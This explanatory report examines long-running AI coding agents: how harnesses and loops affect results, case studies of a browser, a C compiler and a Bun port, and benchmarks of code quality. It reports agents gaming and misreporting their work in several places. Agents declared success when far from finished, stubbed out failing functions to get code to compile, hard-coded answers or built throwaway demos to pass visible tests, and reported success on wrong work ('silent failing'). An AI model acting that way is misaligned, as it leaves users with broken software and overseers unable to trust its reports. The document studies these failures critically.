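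A program can make the decision instead. *BenchmarkAnything* (2026) uses a Ralph loop to turn existing software into tests for processor designs. The loop accepts a converted program only if it builds as a single self-contained file, runs without crashing and completes the part that researchers want to measure. If a check fails, the agent tries to fix the problem, regardless of its own assessment of the work.

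*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) distinguishes using tests to grade finished work from using them throughout a run to decide when to stop. An agent whose tests keep failing can't end the job just by describing its latest attempt as an improvement. But the tests cover only what someone thought to include. In the to-do example, all the tests for shared lists could pass even if the agent had rewritten the login code. A separate check could compare the login files with the originals.

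Tests are less useful for questions such as whether a page looks good, so Anthropic built a harness in which one agent plans an application, another builds it and a third evaluates it. OE Global's *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications* explains that agents consistently overrated their own mediocre work. Anthropic therefore tuned the evaluator to be sceptical and gave it defined criteria. The evaluator tests the running application in a browser and sends feedback to the builder.

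This evaluator is still a language model, so it can make mistakes. InfoQ (2026) notes that people still need to calibrate the scoring and check its quality. Nextpoint reports that a single agent produced unusable software for $9, while the three-agent harness produced a polished product for $200. This was a single comparison, and the second run cost about 22 times as much, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the independent evaluator, from planning, or from doing more work.

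A long run also needs a rule for when to stop trying. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models and found that the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one. Without a limit on time, cost or attempts, a harness that restarts the agent after every failure could keep spending money on a job the agent can't finish.

### How much depends on the harness

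The best way to separate the harness's effect from the model's is to run the same model in several harnesses. On most short coding tasks, changing the harness makes little difference to the success rate. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Repeating a run with nothing changed also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%.

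The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of tasks, the share OpenCode solved was 8 to 9 percentage points lower than with the other harnesses, probably in part because OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue when a response reached the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, the share OpenCode solved was 14 points higher than with mini-SWE-agent.

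Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the model explained 2.7%. All nine combinations solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, which left little room for either to affect the success rate. Each attempt had a 50-minute limit.

The harness can have a much larger effect on cost. With one of Liu and Han's models, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times between harnesses, but success rates differed by only 0 to 8 points. A cheaper harness could let an agent do much more work on the same budget during a run lasting days.

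The harness matters more when the history doesn't fit in the context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model only 20,480 tokens of context and tested two versions of one harness on 169 tasks. The first version kept the whole conversation, while the second shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With the same weights, the model solved 43 tasks using the first version and 72 using the second. Current commercial models have far larger windows, so this gain under severe context limits doesn't indicate what a typical user would see.

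*LoopsBench* comes closer to a long software project. Each task contains many separately tested parts, some of which depend on others. Li, Fang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in six harnesses, with and without an outer loop that made the agent continue unfinished work.

| Harness running GPT-5.4 | Tasks solved without outer loop | Tasks solved with outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 13.4% | 18.8% |
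| Claude Code | 12.5% | 17.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 10.7% | 15.2% |
| OpenHands | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| SWE-agent | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| mini-swe-agent | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The outer loop helped in every harness. With Codex, it raised the number of tasks solved from 15 to 21 out of 112. Codex also solved more than twice as many tasks as mini-swe-agent, a much larger gap than in the tests on shorter tasks. But Codex and Claude Code differed by only one task, so the choice between two well-developed harnesses may still matter little.

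The model mattered at least as much. With Claude Code as the harness and the outer loop on, the success rate ranged from 4.5% with Grok 4.1 Fast to 25.0% with Claude Opus 4.7. Even the best combination left three-quarters of the tasks unsolved, so keeping an agent running doesn't ensure that it finishes the task.

The evidence for runs lasting days is mostly informal. Cursor found that GPT-5.2 followed instructions and stayed focused better than other models in its system, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. This suggests that a harness can carry a job across context windows, but whether the extra time produces useful work still depends largely on the model.

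## What happened in the best-known long coding runs?

Three of the best-known long coding runs produced code that outsiders can download and inspect: a web browser, a C compiler and a port of Bun (a program that runs JavaScript). Companies announced three earlier runs, which lasted 7, more than 24 and more than 30 hours, with few details beyond their length.

In the table, "n.d." means "not disclosed" in the announcement or main account. A test oracle is a test suite or reference program that an agent can use to check whether its output is right.

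| Run and model | Agents at peak | Length | Human input during the run | Test oracle | Cost | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring, Claude Opus 4 | n.d. | 7 hours | n.d. | n.d. | n.d. | The customer |
| Unnamed tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | n.d. | Over 30 hours | n.d. | n.d. | n.d. | Anthropic |
| Unnamed tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | n.d. | Over 24 hours | n.d. | n.d. | n.d. | OpenAI |
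| Browser, GPT-5.2 | About 2,000 | About a week | None | Web standards, screenshots, Rust compiler | n.d. | Cursor, outside developers, a code-analysis firm |
| C compiler, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Two weeks | New tests and roles | Compiler test suites, an existing compiler | Just under $20,000 | Its author, an outside compiler expert |
| Bun port, pre-release Claude Fable 5 | About 64 | 11 days | Monitoring on most days | Bun's existing tests | About $165,000 | Its author, early users |

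### Three claims about hours

When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it relayed a claim from Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, that the model had spent seven hours refactoring open-source code (restructuring it without changing what it does). The announcement didn't include the resulting code or any information about cost or defects.

The claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, is even vaguer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* says only that the company had seen the model stay focused for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks. An unnamed customer quoted in the announcement also mentions more than 30 hours of autonomous coding but doesn't describe a project. Press reports at the time described a chat application of about 11,000 lines. The announcement doesn't mention it, so readers can't check there what the application did or how well it worked.

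If the reports are right, the run produced 11,000 lines in 30 hours, or about six lines a minute. At ten tokens a line, the finished code would be 110,000 tokens. A model writing 50 tokens a second for 30 hours would produce 5.4 million, so the finished code would be about 2% of that. The rest of the run would have gone to thinking, tool calls, discarded code and waiting, and outsiders can't tell how much of that was useful.

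OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max worked for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations has the same gaps. All three claims are plausible given the later runs, but none comes with anything outsiders can test.

### Cursor's browser

Wilson Lin of Cursor started FastRender in late 2025 as a personal project to build a web browser from scratch in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many kinds of mistake. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 did badly. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that it lost track of what it was doing and often declared success when it was far from finished.

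Cursor then switched to OpenAI's models and ran many agents at once, with planners handing out tasks to workers. In an interview with Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, Lin said that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, roughly 300 on each machine, and that the longest continuous run lasted about a week (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*).

"No human help" describes only the week-long run. People could stop a run once it had started, but they couldn't steer the agents. The whole project took about three weeks, and Lin changed the instructions during that time. An early version of the browser had an architecture that couldn't grow into a complete browser, which he blames on his own specification.

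The agents had copies of the official web standards in the repository. The Rust compiler caught some of their errors, and in the earlier stages they compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. These checks are useful but weaker than a test suite, because a page can look right and still break when someone clicks on it. Lin's accounts don't include a score on any standard browser test.

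Cursor hasn't published the cost, though Lin mentions trillions of tokens. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) repeats an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices. A status screen from a later run, which Lin showed Willison, suggests a lower total. That run had processed about 13.4 billion tokens in 46 hours and had nine planners and 111 active tasks. At the same rate per agent, 2,000 agents would process about 0.8 trillion tokens in a week. The later run may not have been typical, but the calculation is a reason to be wary of the higher estimate.

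The resulting browser could display GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, though rather slowly. JavaScript, which most modern sites need, didn't work because one agent had put it behind a switch and left it off while others were still building the engine. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, as saying he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

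#### Did it compile?

Cursor published its account on 14 January 2026. Two days later, a pseudonymous developer tried to build the browser and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026), the developer reports checking the latest 100 commits and finding none that compiled cleanly. The project's automated checks were failing too, and Cursor had supplied no build instructions.

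By 19 January, Cursor had added instructions, which Willison followed on a Mac to get a working browser. Google's home page and his own site were legible but had obvious faults, such as unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign beside the search button.

The published code didn't compile when embedding-shapes tried it, but it did a few days later. The evidence isn't enough to support the developer's further suggestion that the code had apparently never been able to build. The 100 commits checked were about 0.3% of the project's nearly 30,000, and the agents could have made them in six minutes at their peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour.

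Lin says he let the agents commit code with small errors because requiring every commit to be perfect had brought the whole system to a halt. He says the errors were soon fixed and didn't accumulate. That is compatible with a hundred broken commits in a row, since with so many agents at work there may always be an error somewhere, even if each one is fixed quickly. But a user needs one version in which everything works at once. Lin accepts that such a system needs a final clean-up pass before release, but Cursor apparently published the browser without one.

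#### Was it built from scratch?

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the rendering engine was "from-scratch in Rust" and listed its parts. nindalf, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted the list and pointed to three existing libraries among the project's dependencies. Willison discussed three more with Lin. Together, they touch every part on Truell's list:

| Part on Truell's list | Existing library | What the library handles |
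|---|---|---|
| HTML parsing | html5ever | Reading HTML |
| CSS cascade | cssparser | Reading CSS, but not working out which rules apply |
| Layout | Taffy | Flexbox and grid layouts, but not block, inline or table layouts |
| Text shaping | HarfBuzz | Choosing and positioning the characters' shapes |
| Painting | Skia | Drawing 2D graphics |
| JavaScript | QuickJS | Running JavaScript, alongside the agents' own unfinished engine |

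nindalf called the result "just servo", after a browser engine that Mozilla started, and R&D World also describes the code as using Servo. html5ever and cssparser do come from the Servo project, but they only read the page's code and don't draw the page. Willison's reply was that the rendering faults themselves show that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing engine. "From scratch" was still a considerable overstatement. Lin concedes that the agents should perhaps have written some of these parts themselves, and says that he had never told them which libraries were off limits. An agent added QuickJS because it didn't want to wait for the agents building the JavaScript engine. In a later run, he gave them an explicit list.

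Software Improvement Group ran the code through its analysis tool and gave it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. It sells the tool and didn't test how well the browser works, but the score fits Lin's description of a research project whose code he expected to have imperfections.

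Even the size of the browser is uncertain. Lin reports more than one million lines of code, Willison about 1.6 million, and Truell and Software Improvement Group more than three million. The counts may differ because only some include libraries copied into the project.

### Carlini's C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes how he had Claude Opus 4.6 write one in Rust, with the goal of compiling Linux. Carlini is a researcher at Anthropic, so this too is a developer's account of its own model.

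Carlini's sixteen agents worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions. If they all ran day and night, the average session lasted about 2.7 hours. Each agent ran in a simple loop, like the Ralph loop, and chose its own next task. It claimed the task by creating a small text file with the task's name. If another agent tried to claim the same task, Git forced it to choose a different one. Locks probably worked better for Carlini than for Cursor because each of his agents locked a separate task instead of waiting for one shared file.

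Carlini set some of the design in advance, but put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received. He kept the test output short so that it wouldn't fill the context window. Claude can't track time and would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them. Late in the run, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes. He also gave some agents specialised jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticising the design.

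At first, the agents checked their work against a collection of compiler test suites. Each agent could pick a different failing test, so all sixteen could work without getting in each other's way. When 99% of the tests passed, each agent moved on to a different open-source program and tried to compile it.

This stopped working when the agents reached Linux, which was effectively a single enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved the problem with GCC, a widely used C compiler that he could trust to be right:

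1. The harness compiles most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler.
2. If the result works, the bug isn't in the selected files.
3. If it fails, the harness recompiles some of the selected files with GCC and tries again, which narrows down the bug.

If Claude's compiler mishandles one file out of 1,000, halving the number of files that could be at fault with each build finds it in about ten builds. Each agent could now look for a different bug in a different set of files. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and the agents needed another method to find those.

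The agents read two billion tokens and wrote 140 million, for a total of just under $20,000. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines, so they wrote about 1,400 tokens per line. If a line is roughly ten tokens, less than 1% of what they wrote ended up in the final program.

The compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three processor families. It also compiles several large programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg, and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

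Carlini openly describes the compiler's defects. It has no reliable assembler or linker (the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program), so his demonstration used GCC's. The code it generates is slower than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. It also needs GCC to compile the first stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because that stage must fit into 32 kilobytes and the version Claude's compiler produced took up more than 60. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded, because fixes and new features often broke things that had worked.

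Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, wrote the most informative outside review, *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). After reading the code and its history, he judged it a competent textbook design, like one a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. He also found choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than handling C in general, and he thinks the project's bug tracker confirms that the compiler won't work well on code outside its test suite.

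Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. Lattner points out that GCC and LLVM, the compiler project that Clang belongs to, were clearly in Claude's training data, and says that Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". He doesn't regard this as cheating, since he learned from GCC himself. But because Claude had trained on existing compilers, the run is better evidence that a model can assemble known techniques into a large working system than that it can devise new ones.

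### Sumner's port of Bun

Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Small mistakes in this had caused a steady stream of leaks and crashes. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the task as a mechanical port of 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust, with as few changes in behaviour as possible. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

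Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The port took 11 days, from 3 to 14 May 2026, with about 64 agents working at once at the peak. He divided the work into about 50 workflows, each a loop for one kind of job, such as translating files or fixing failed tests. In a typical loop, one agent wrote a change, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning.

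Sumner was far more involved than Lin had been during the browser run. He spent about three hours working out a porting guide with Claude, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. On most days he read the agents' output himself. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

He had to do this several times. Two minutes after the full translation began, agents were interfering with one another's unfinished work through Git, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped within a few hours.

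Translating the files took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of the new code worked at first. Sumner counted about 16,000 compiler errors. The Pragmatic Engineer's figure of 1,600 is probably a mistake, since Sumner repeats the higher number.

Bun's existing tests are written in TypeScript, not Zig, so Sumner could run the same tests on the old and new versions. On Linux, the suite made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after its first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once the whole suite passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests.

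At list prices, the port cost around $165,000. The agents wrote 690 million tokens and read about 78 billion, including 72 billion that the provider had already processed and stored. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That would be roughly 6,000 working hours, compared with up to 17,000 agent-hours if all 64 agents ran throughout the 11 days.

The new version fixes 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the old one and handles web requests about 3–5% faster. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Some of these improvements came from work that Sumner's team did after the agents' 11-day port.

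The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and then broke), all of which Sumner says his team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, a command inside an assertion (a check that something is true) always runs. The agents chose a Rust version that is left out of the program users receive, along with any command inside it. One such command updated the list of files that a web page reloads when they change, so reloading worked for developers testing Bun but sometimes broke for users.

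In another case, an agent left a temporary number in the code with a comment that a later phase should replace it, but nobody replaced it. The number lowered a limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. More than a million checks had missed both faults.

About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its memory checks. Sumner expects that share to fall as the team makes the code more typical of Rust.

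There is less evidence from outside checks than from the tests. Prisma, a database company, tried the new version on memory and connection problems it had had with the old one, and reported that they were gone. Sumner also says Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code. This is good evidence that people are using the port, but it is not an independent review of the code. Another Claude product did the 11 rounds of security review that Sumner mentions.

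### What one successful run can establish

A working product proves that success is possible under the conditions of that run, which include the people and their preparation as well as the model and the harness. Sumner had created the program that the agents were porting, and Carlini built a special test harness when his agents got stuck. Someone with the same model and a vaguer idea of what to check might get a much worse result.

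One success gives hardly any information about how often such runs succeed. If each attempt has a chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88%. A company that publishes only its best run could therefore have an impressive example even if nine out of ten attempts fail. Even if the company made only one attempt and it worked, we could rule out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

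Carlini reduces this problem a little by reporting earlier failures on the same task. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big project. For the Bun port, it isn't even clear what would count as one attempt, because Sumner kept adjusting the process until it worked. We therefore can't use the port to calculate a success rate for agents working alone.

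Run length is also a poor measure of difficulty or quality. After criticising Cursor's browser, embedding-shapes built another one by directing a single Codex agent for three days. It has 20,000 lines and uses no outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system to draw images and text. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it displayed his own site with everything in the right place except for one missing image. Cursor's agents may have worked for as many as 336,000 agent-hours in their week, compared with at most 72 for the single agent. Cursor's project was broader, since it included an unfinished JavaScript engine, and Lin's main aim was to study how agents work together. But for displaying a simple page, the extra time and code seem to have made very little difference.

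Compilers and ports are also well suited to agents. A compiler either produces a working program or doesn't, and anyone building a new C compiler can compare it with GCC. Lattner adds that compilers have a clear, well-documented structure that models can learn from existing code. In a port, the old program defines almost everything the new one should do. An agent can make thousands of mistakes on these jobs and still finish, provided the tests catch most of them.

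Still, a lot of valuable work is like this. Companies put a lot of effort into moving software to new languages, replacing old libraries and adapting code to new systems, and Lattner expects AI to take over much of it. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the port, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same kinds of bug one at a time. Cursor also used its agents to move its own product from one web framework to another. The job took over three weeks, added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000. The result passed the automated tests, though Lin said it still needed careful review.

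This reply is convincing for projects that already have good tests. Many don't, and writing the tests can take longer than the agents need to pass them. Bun's test suite was developed alongside the project over several years. Tests also miss whatever their writers didn't think to measure, which in these runs included how fast the compiled code ran and how easy the browser would be to change. Lattner points out that no test suite exists for an idea nobody has had yet, so people still have to decide what counts as a good result for a new product.

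## How good is the code that long runs produce?

Code from long runs usually passes the tests the agent could see while working. It does much worse on hidden tests, and worse still when agents have to keep extending it. Most of the controlled evidence comes from jobs that take an agent minutes or hours, and hardly any from runs lasting days.

### Four standards and one small function

Code can meet four different standards:

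1. It passes the visible tests, which the agent can run as it works.
2. It passes hidden tests, which check the same requirements in ways the agent hasn't seen.
3. A maintainer (someone responsible for the project) would accept it.
4. It stays easy to change.

Suppose a user asks for a function that converts durations such as "1h 30m" into minutes. The agent can run three tests: "45m" should give 45, "10h" should give 600, and "1h 30m" should give 90. It writes this:

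```python
def minutes(text):
    if text == "1h 30m":
        return 90
    if text.endswith("h"):
        return int(text[:-1]) * 60
    return int(text[:-1])
```

The function passes all three visible tests but crashes on a hidden test with "2h 15m", because it tries to read "2h 15" as a number. A maintainer would reject the code for its hard-coded answer. If the user later wants it to handle days, the next programmer will have to start again, because the function doesn't split a duration into parts.

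Code can also meet the first two standards but fail the third. A corrected function could pass every hidden test, but a maintainer might still reject it because the project already has a duration parser.

*Building to the Test* (2026) describes a larger version of this problem. Agents were asked to write a software library. When they could use the tests as they worked, they implemented the tested features in a throwaway demo and left the library itself unused or missing. Without the tests, they built too little of the library.

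### How far visible tests overstate quality

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the first two standards on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. In each task, the visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets of tests.

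Agents running in Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible tests, depending on how the outer loop chose which version to improve. More rounds of improvement didn't reliably close this gap, and in the worst runs it often grew.

The gap was also wider on larger programs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. At the 90th percentile, which reflects the worst runs rather than typical ones, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

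Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploits the measure of success instead of doing the job. But an agent that honestly tries to combine the features and fails produces the same gap, so the result is better evidence of how much visible tests overstate quality than of the agents' intent. The open models included DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, which were recent when the paper appeared in May 2026.

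*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 much longer tasks, with an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. The leading agents of mid-2026 solved fewer than 30% of them.

### What maintainers accept

Maintainers reject many fixes that pass a benchmark's tests. Four maintainers of the open-source Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent-written fixes for problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Most of the fixes had passed its tests, and the maintainers didn't know whether a person or an agent had written each one.

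The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had already merged them all. Relative to this human baseline, a 34% acceptance rate for an agent would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent fixes that passed the tests. Sometimes they objected to style, but in other cases the fix broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

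The models in that comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after comments. The human fixes were also small, averaging about 17 lines. The comparison therefore shows that code can pass tests without satisfying a maintainer, but it doesn't measure how often maintainers would accept the output of a long run.

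Merge decisions in real projects cover more code, but they don't always involve careful review. Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which someone else can review before merging it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61.38% of them, though some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. Agents wrote 71.58% of the review comments.

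Dan Holloran, a developer, has agents work on eight of his projects five times a day. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026), he reports that one run opened 36 pull requests and that he merged 33 of them within a few hours. The code had to pass the project's checks and a review by a second model before he saw it, and only he could merge it. If "a few hours" means three, he had less than six minutes on average for each change he merged. This is one person's account of one productive run, and he was judging code for his own projects.

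### Extending the agent's own code

The fourth standard is the hardest to test because it depends on changes nobody has requested yet. Several benchmarks test it by making an agent build on its own earlier work.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 36 programs from scratch and extend each one over three to eight rounds. One program, a search tool for source code, handles only Python at first, and later rounds add other languages, searches by structure and automatic fixes. An agent that assumes Python everywhere in the first round will have a lot to rewrite. Every round began in a fresh session with the existing code and a new specification, and the agents never saw the tests.

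None of the 15 models got any program completely right in every round. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests in 14.8% of rounds. This is a strict measure because it includes the tests from earlier rounds, so one early mistake can make every later round fail. GPT 5.5 passed all of the current round's tests in 28.1% of rounds, and the tests of core features in 66.8%. It often got the main feature working but mishandled errors and unusual cases. The newest models tested, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from spring 2026.

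Orlanski and colleagues also measured how much of each program's complexity sat in overgrown functions, which they call erosion. They gave each function a weight:

weight = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. A function with 12 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 12 × 10 = 120. If the program's other functions all have ten paths or fewer and weigh 80 in total, erosion is 120 / 200, or 0.6.

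Agent code had an average erosion score of 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' programs and 53% of the open-source projects. In one of Claude Opus 4.7's programs, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds. About 44% of lines in agent code were redundant or duplicated, compared with 19% in the open-source projects.

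A small program that an agent writes from scratch isn't closely comparable to an established project. It is also unclear how much erosion hurts. Telling GPT 5.5 to avoid bloated code cut the erosion in its code from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. This suggests that tangled code wasn't the main reason for its failures.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 98 development goals from the histories of seven open-source projects. Scores exceeded 80% when agents worked on each goal in isolation. When agents had to build on their own earlier work, the best score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). Agents added features steadily but broke existing ones faster than they repaired them. *SWE-CI* (2026) reports the same weakness across 20 models, which had particular trouble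 avoiding new faults in code that already worked.

### Broken code or code that is hard to change?

An agent may do worse on its own code because that code is already broken, or because it works but is hard to build on. Running the same task on human code and on agent code helps tell these explanations apart.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, they ran each agent once starting from the developers' earlier code and once starting from its own. They tested five agent systems with two models from 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table shows how often an agent completed the new task while passing all earlier tests.

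| State of the agent's own earlier code | Later tasks | Success on developers' code | Success on its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The loss came almost entirely from code that was already failing. Part of the loss is built into the measure, because an agent that inherits a failing test has to fix it to succeed, even though nobody asked it to. But on those 1,349 tasks, agents also completed the new task itself 7.6 points less often than on the developers' code. In one project, an agent reused its own faulty logic from the first change and failed the second, although it had solved the second when starting from the developers' code.

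Building on the agent's earlier code was no measurable disadvantage when that code had passed all the tests, which is encouraging for projects with thorough tests. But the changes were small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' versions, and a long run would make far more than three of them.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They removed the bodies of functions from real projects and had agents write new ones. They kept only the versions that passed the existing tests, then gave an agent a further task on either the rewritten code or the original human code. Across four models and four benchmarks, agents succeeded less often on agent code in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro.

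The usual complexity measures mostly did not predict when agent code would cause trouble. The clearest warning signs were small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors. For example, two functions might handle valid requests identically but handle an empty one differently, and the existing tests might not cover that case.

Differences in the models and tasks could explain why the two experiments disagree. Patel and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both from 2025, and newer models may write better code. Their follow-up tasks also depended directly on the functions that the agents had rewritten, whereas about a quarter of the later tasks in the experiment by Pan and colleagues were independent of the earlier changes. The results are also closer than they first appear, because Pan and colleagues do not rule out a small penalty. For the new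 task alone, their confidence interval for code that passes its tests runs from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 1.1.

Both experiments measured how easily another agent could change the code, which may not match how easily a person could. He et al., whose study of a software company is discussed below, cite a controlled experiment in which people who later worked on AI-assisted code found it no harder to maintain. That code came from people working with AI, not from long unattended runs.

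### Mutation testing and silent failure

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests detects faults. A tool introduces a small fault into the program, such as a minus in place of a plus, and runs the tests. The fault is detected if at least one test fails. The tool repeats this with many faults, and the mutation score is the share that the tests detect.

Suppose the agent replaces its duration function with a proper one that converts each part to minutes and adds it to a running total. The tool then changes this function so that each part overwrites the total. "1h 30m" now gives 30, and the third test catches the fault. With only the first two tests, the fault would survive because neither "45m" nor "10h" has a second part, and the developer would know to add a test with a two-part duration.

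A surviving fault shows that the tests would miss it, but the original program may not contain it. A high score doesn't prove that the program is right either. The agent's first function crashes on "2h 15m", yet it would get an excellent score because the three tests would catch nearly any small change to it. Mutation testing misses this problem because it can only alter existing code, and the function crashes because of code the agent never wrote.

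Jason Gorman, a software trainer, argues in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (Gorman, 2026) that reliable long runs are highly improbable and that many people who report them haven't noticed the faults. He describes "silent failing", in which an agent gets one task wrong, reports success, and carries the error into later tasks. He relies on mutation testing, which he says "usually reveals" a high probability that the code is broken without its owner knowing.

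Gorman gives no mutation scores or counts of projects and faults, so readers can't check this claim. Even many surviving faults would show only that the tests were weak, not that the programs were broken. He overstates when he says that his named examples, Cursor's browser and Anthropic's C compiler, didn't work, since both partly worked despite serious defects.

Gorman's account of how errors spread has better support. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents seldom repaired the failures they inherited, and those failures made the next task harder. Zhao and colleagues found programs that passed every visible test but failed most or all of the hidden ones. Gorman is also right that the famous runs don't establish reliability.

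It doesn't follow that most reported successes are false, or that he is right to suspect that nobody will ever achieve reliable autonomy with this kind of technology. To estimate how common silent failure is, someone would need to take a random sample of finished runs, including unpublished ones, and have independent testers look for faults. Mutation scores would help the testers judge the projects' own tests, but the testers would also need hidden tests.

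### Twice the pull requests, with supervision

Evidence from one company suggests that agent code does not usually fail soon after people start using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

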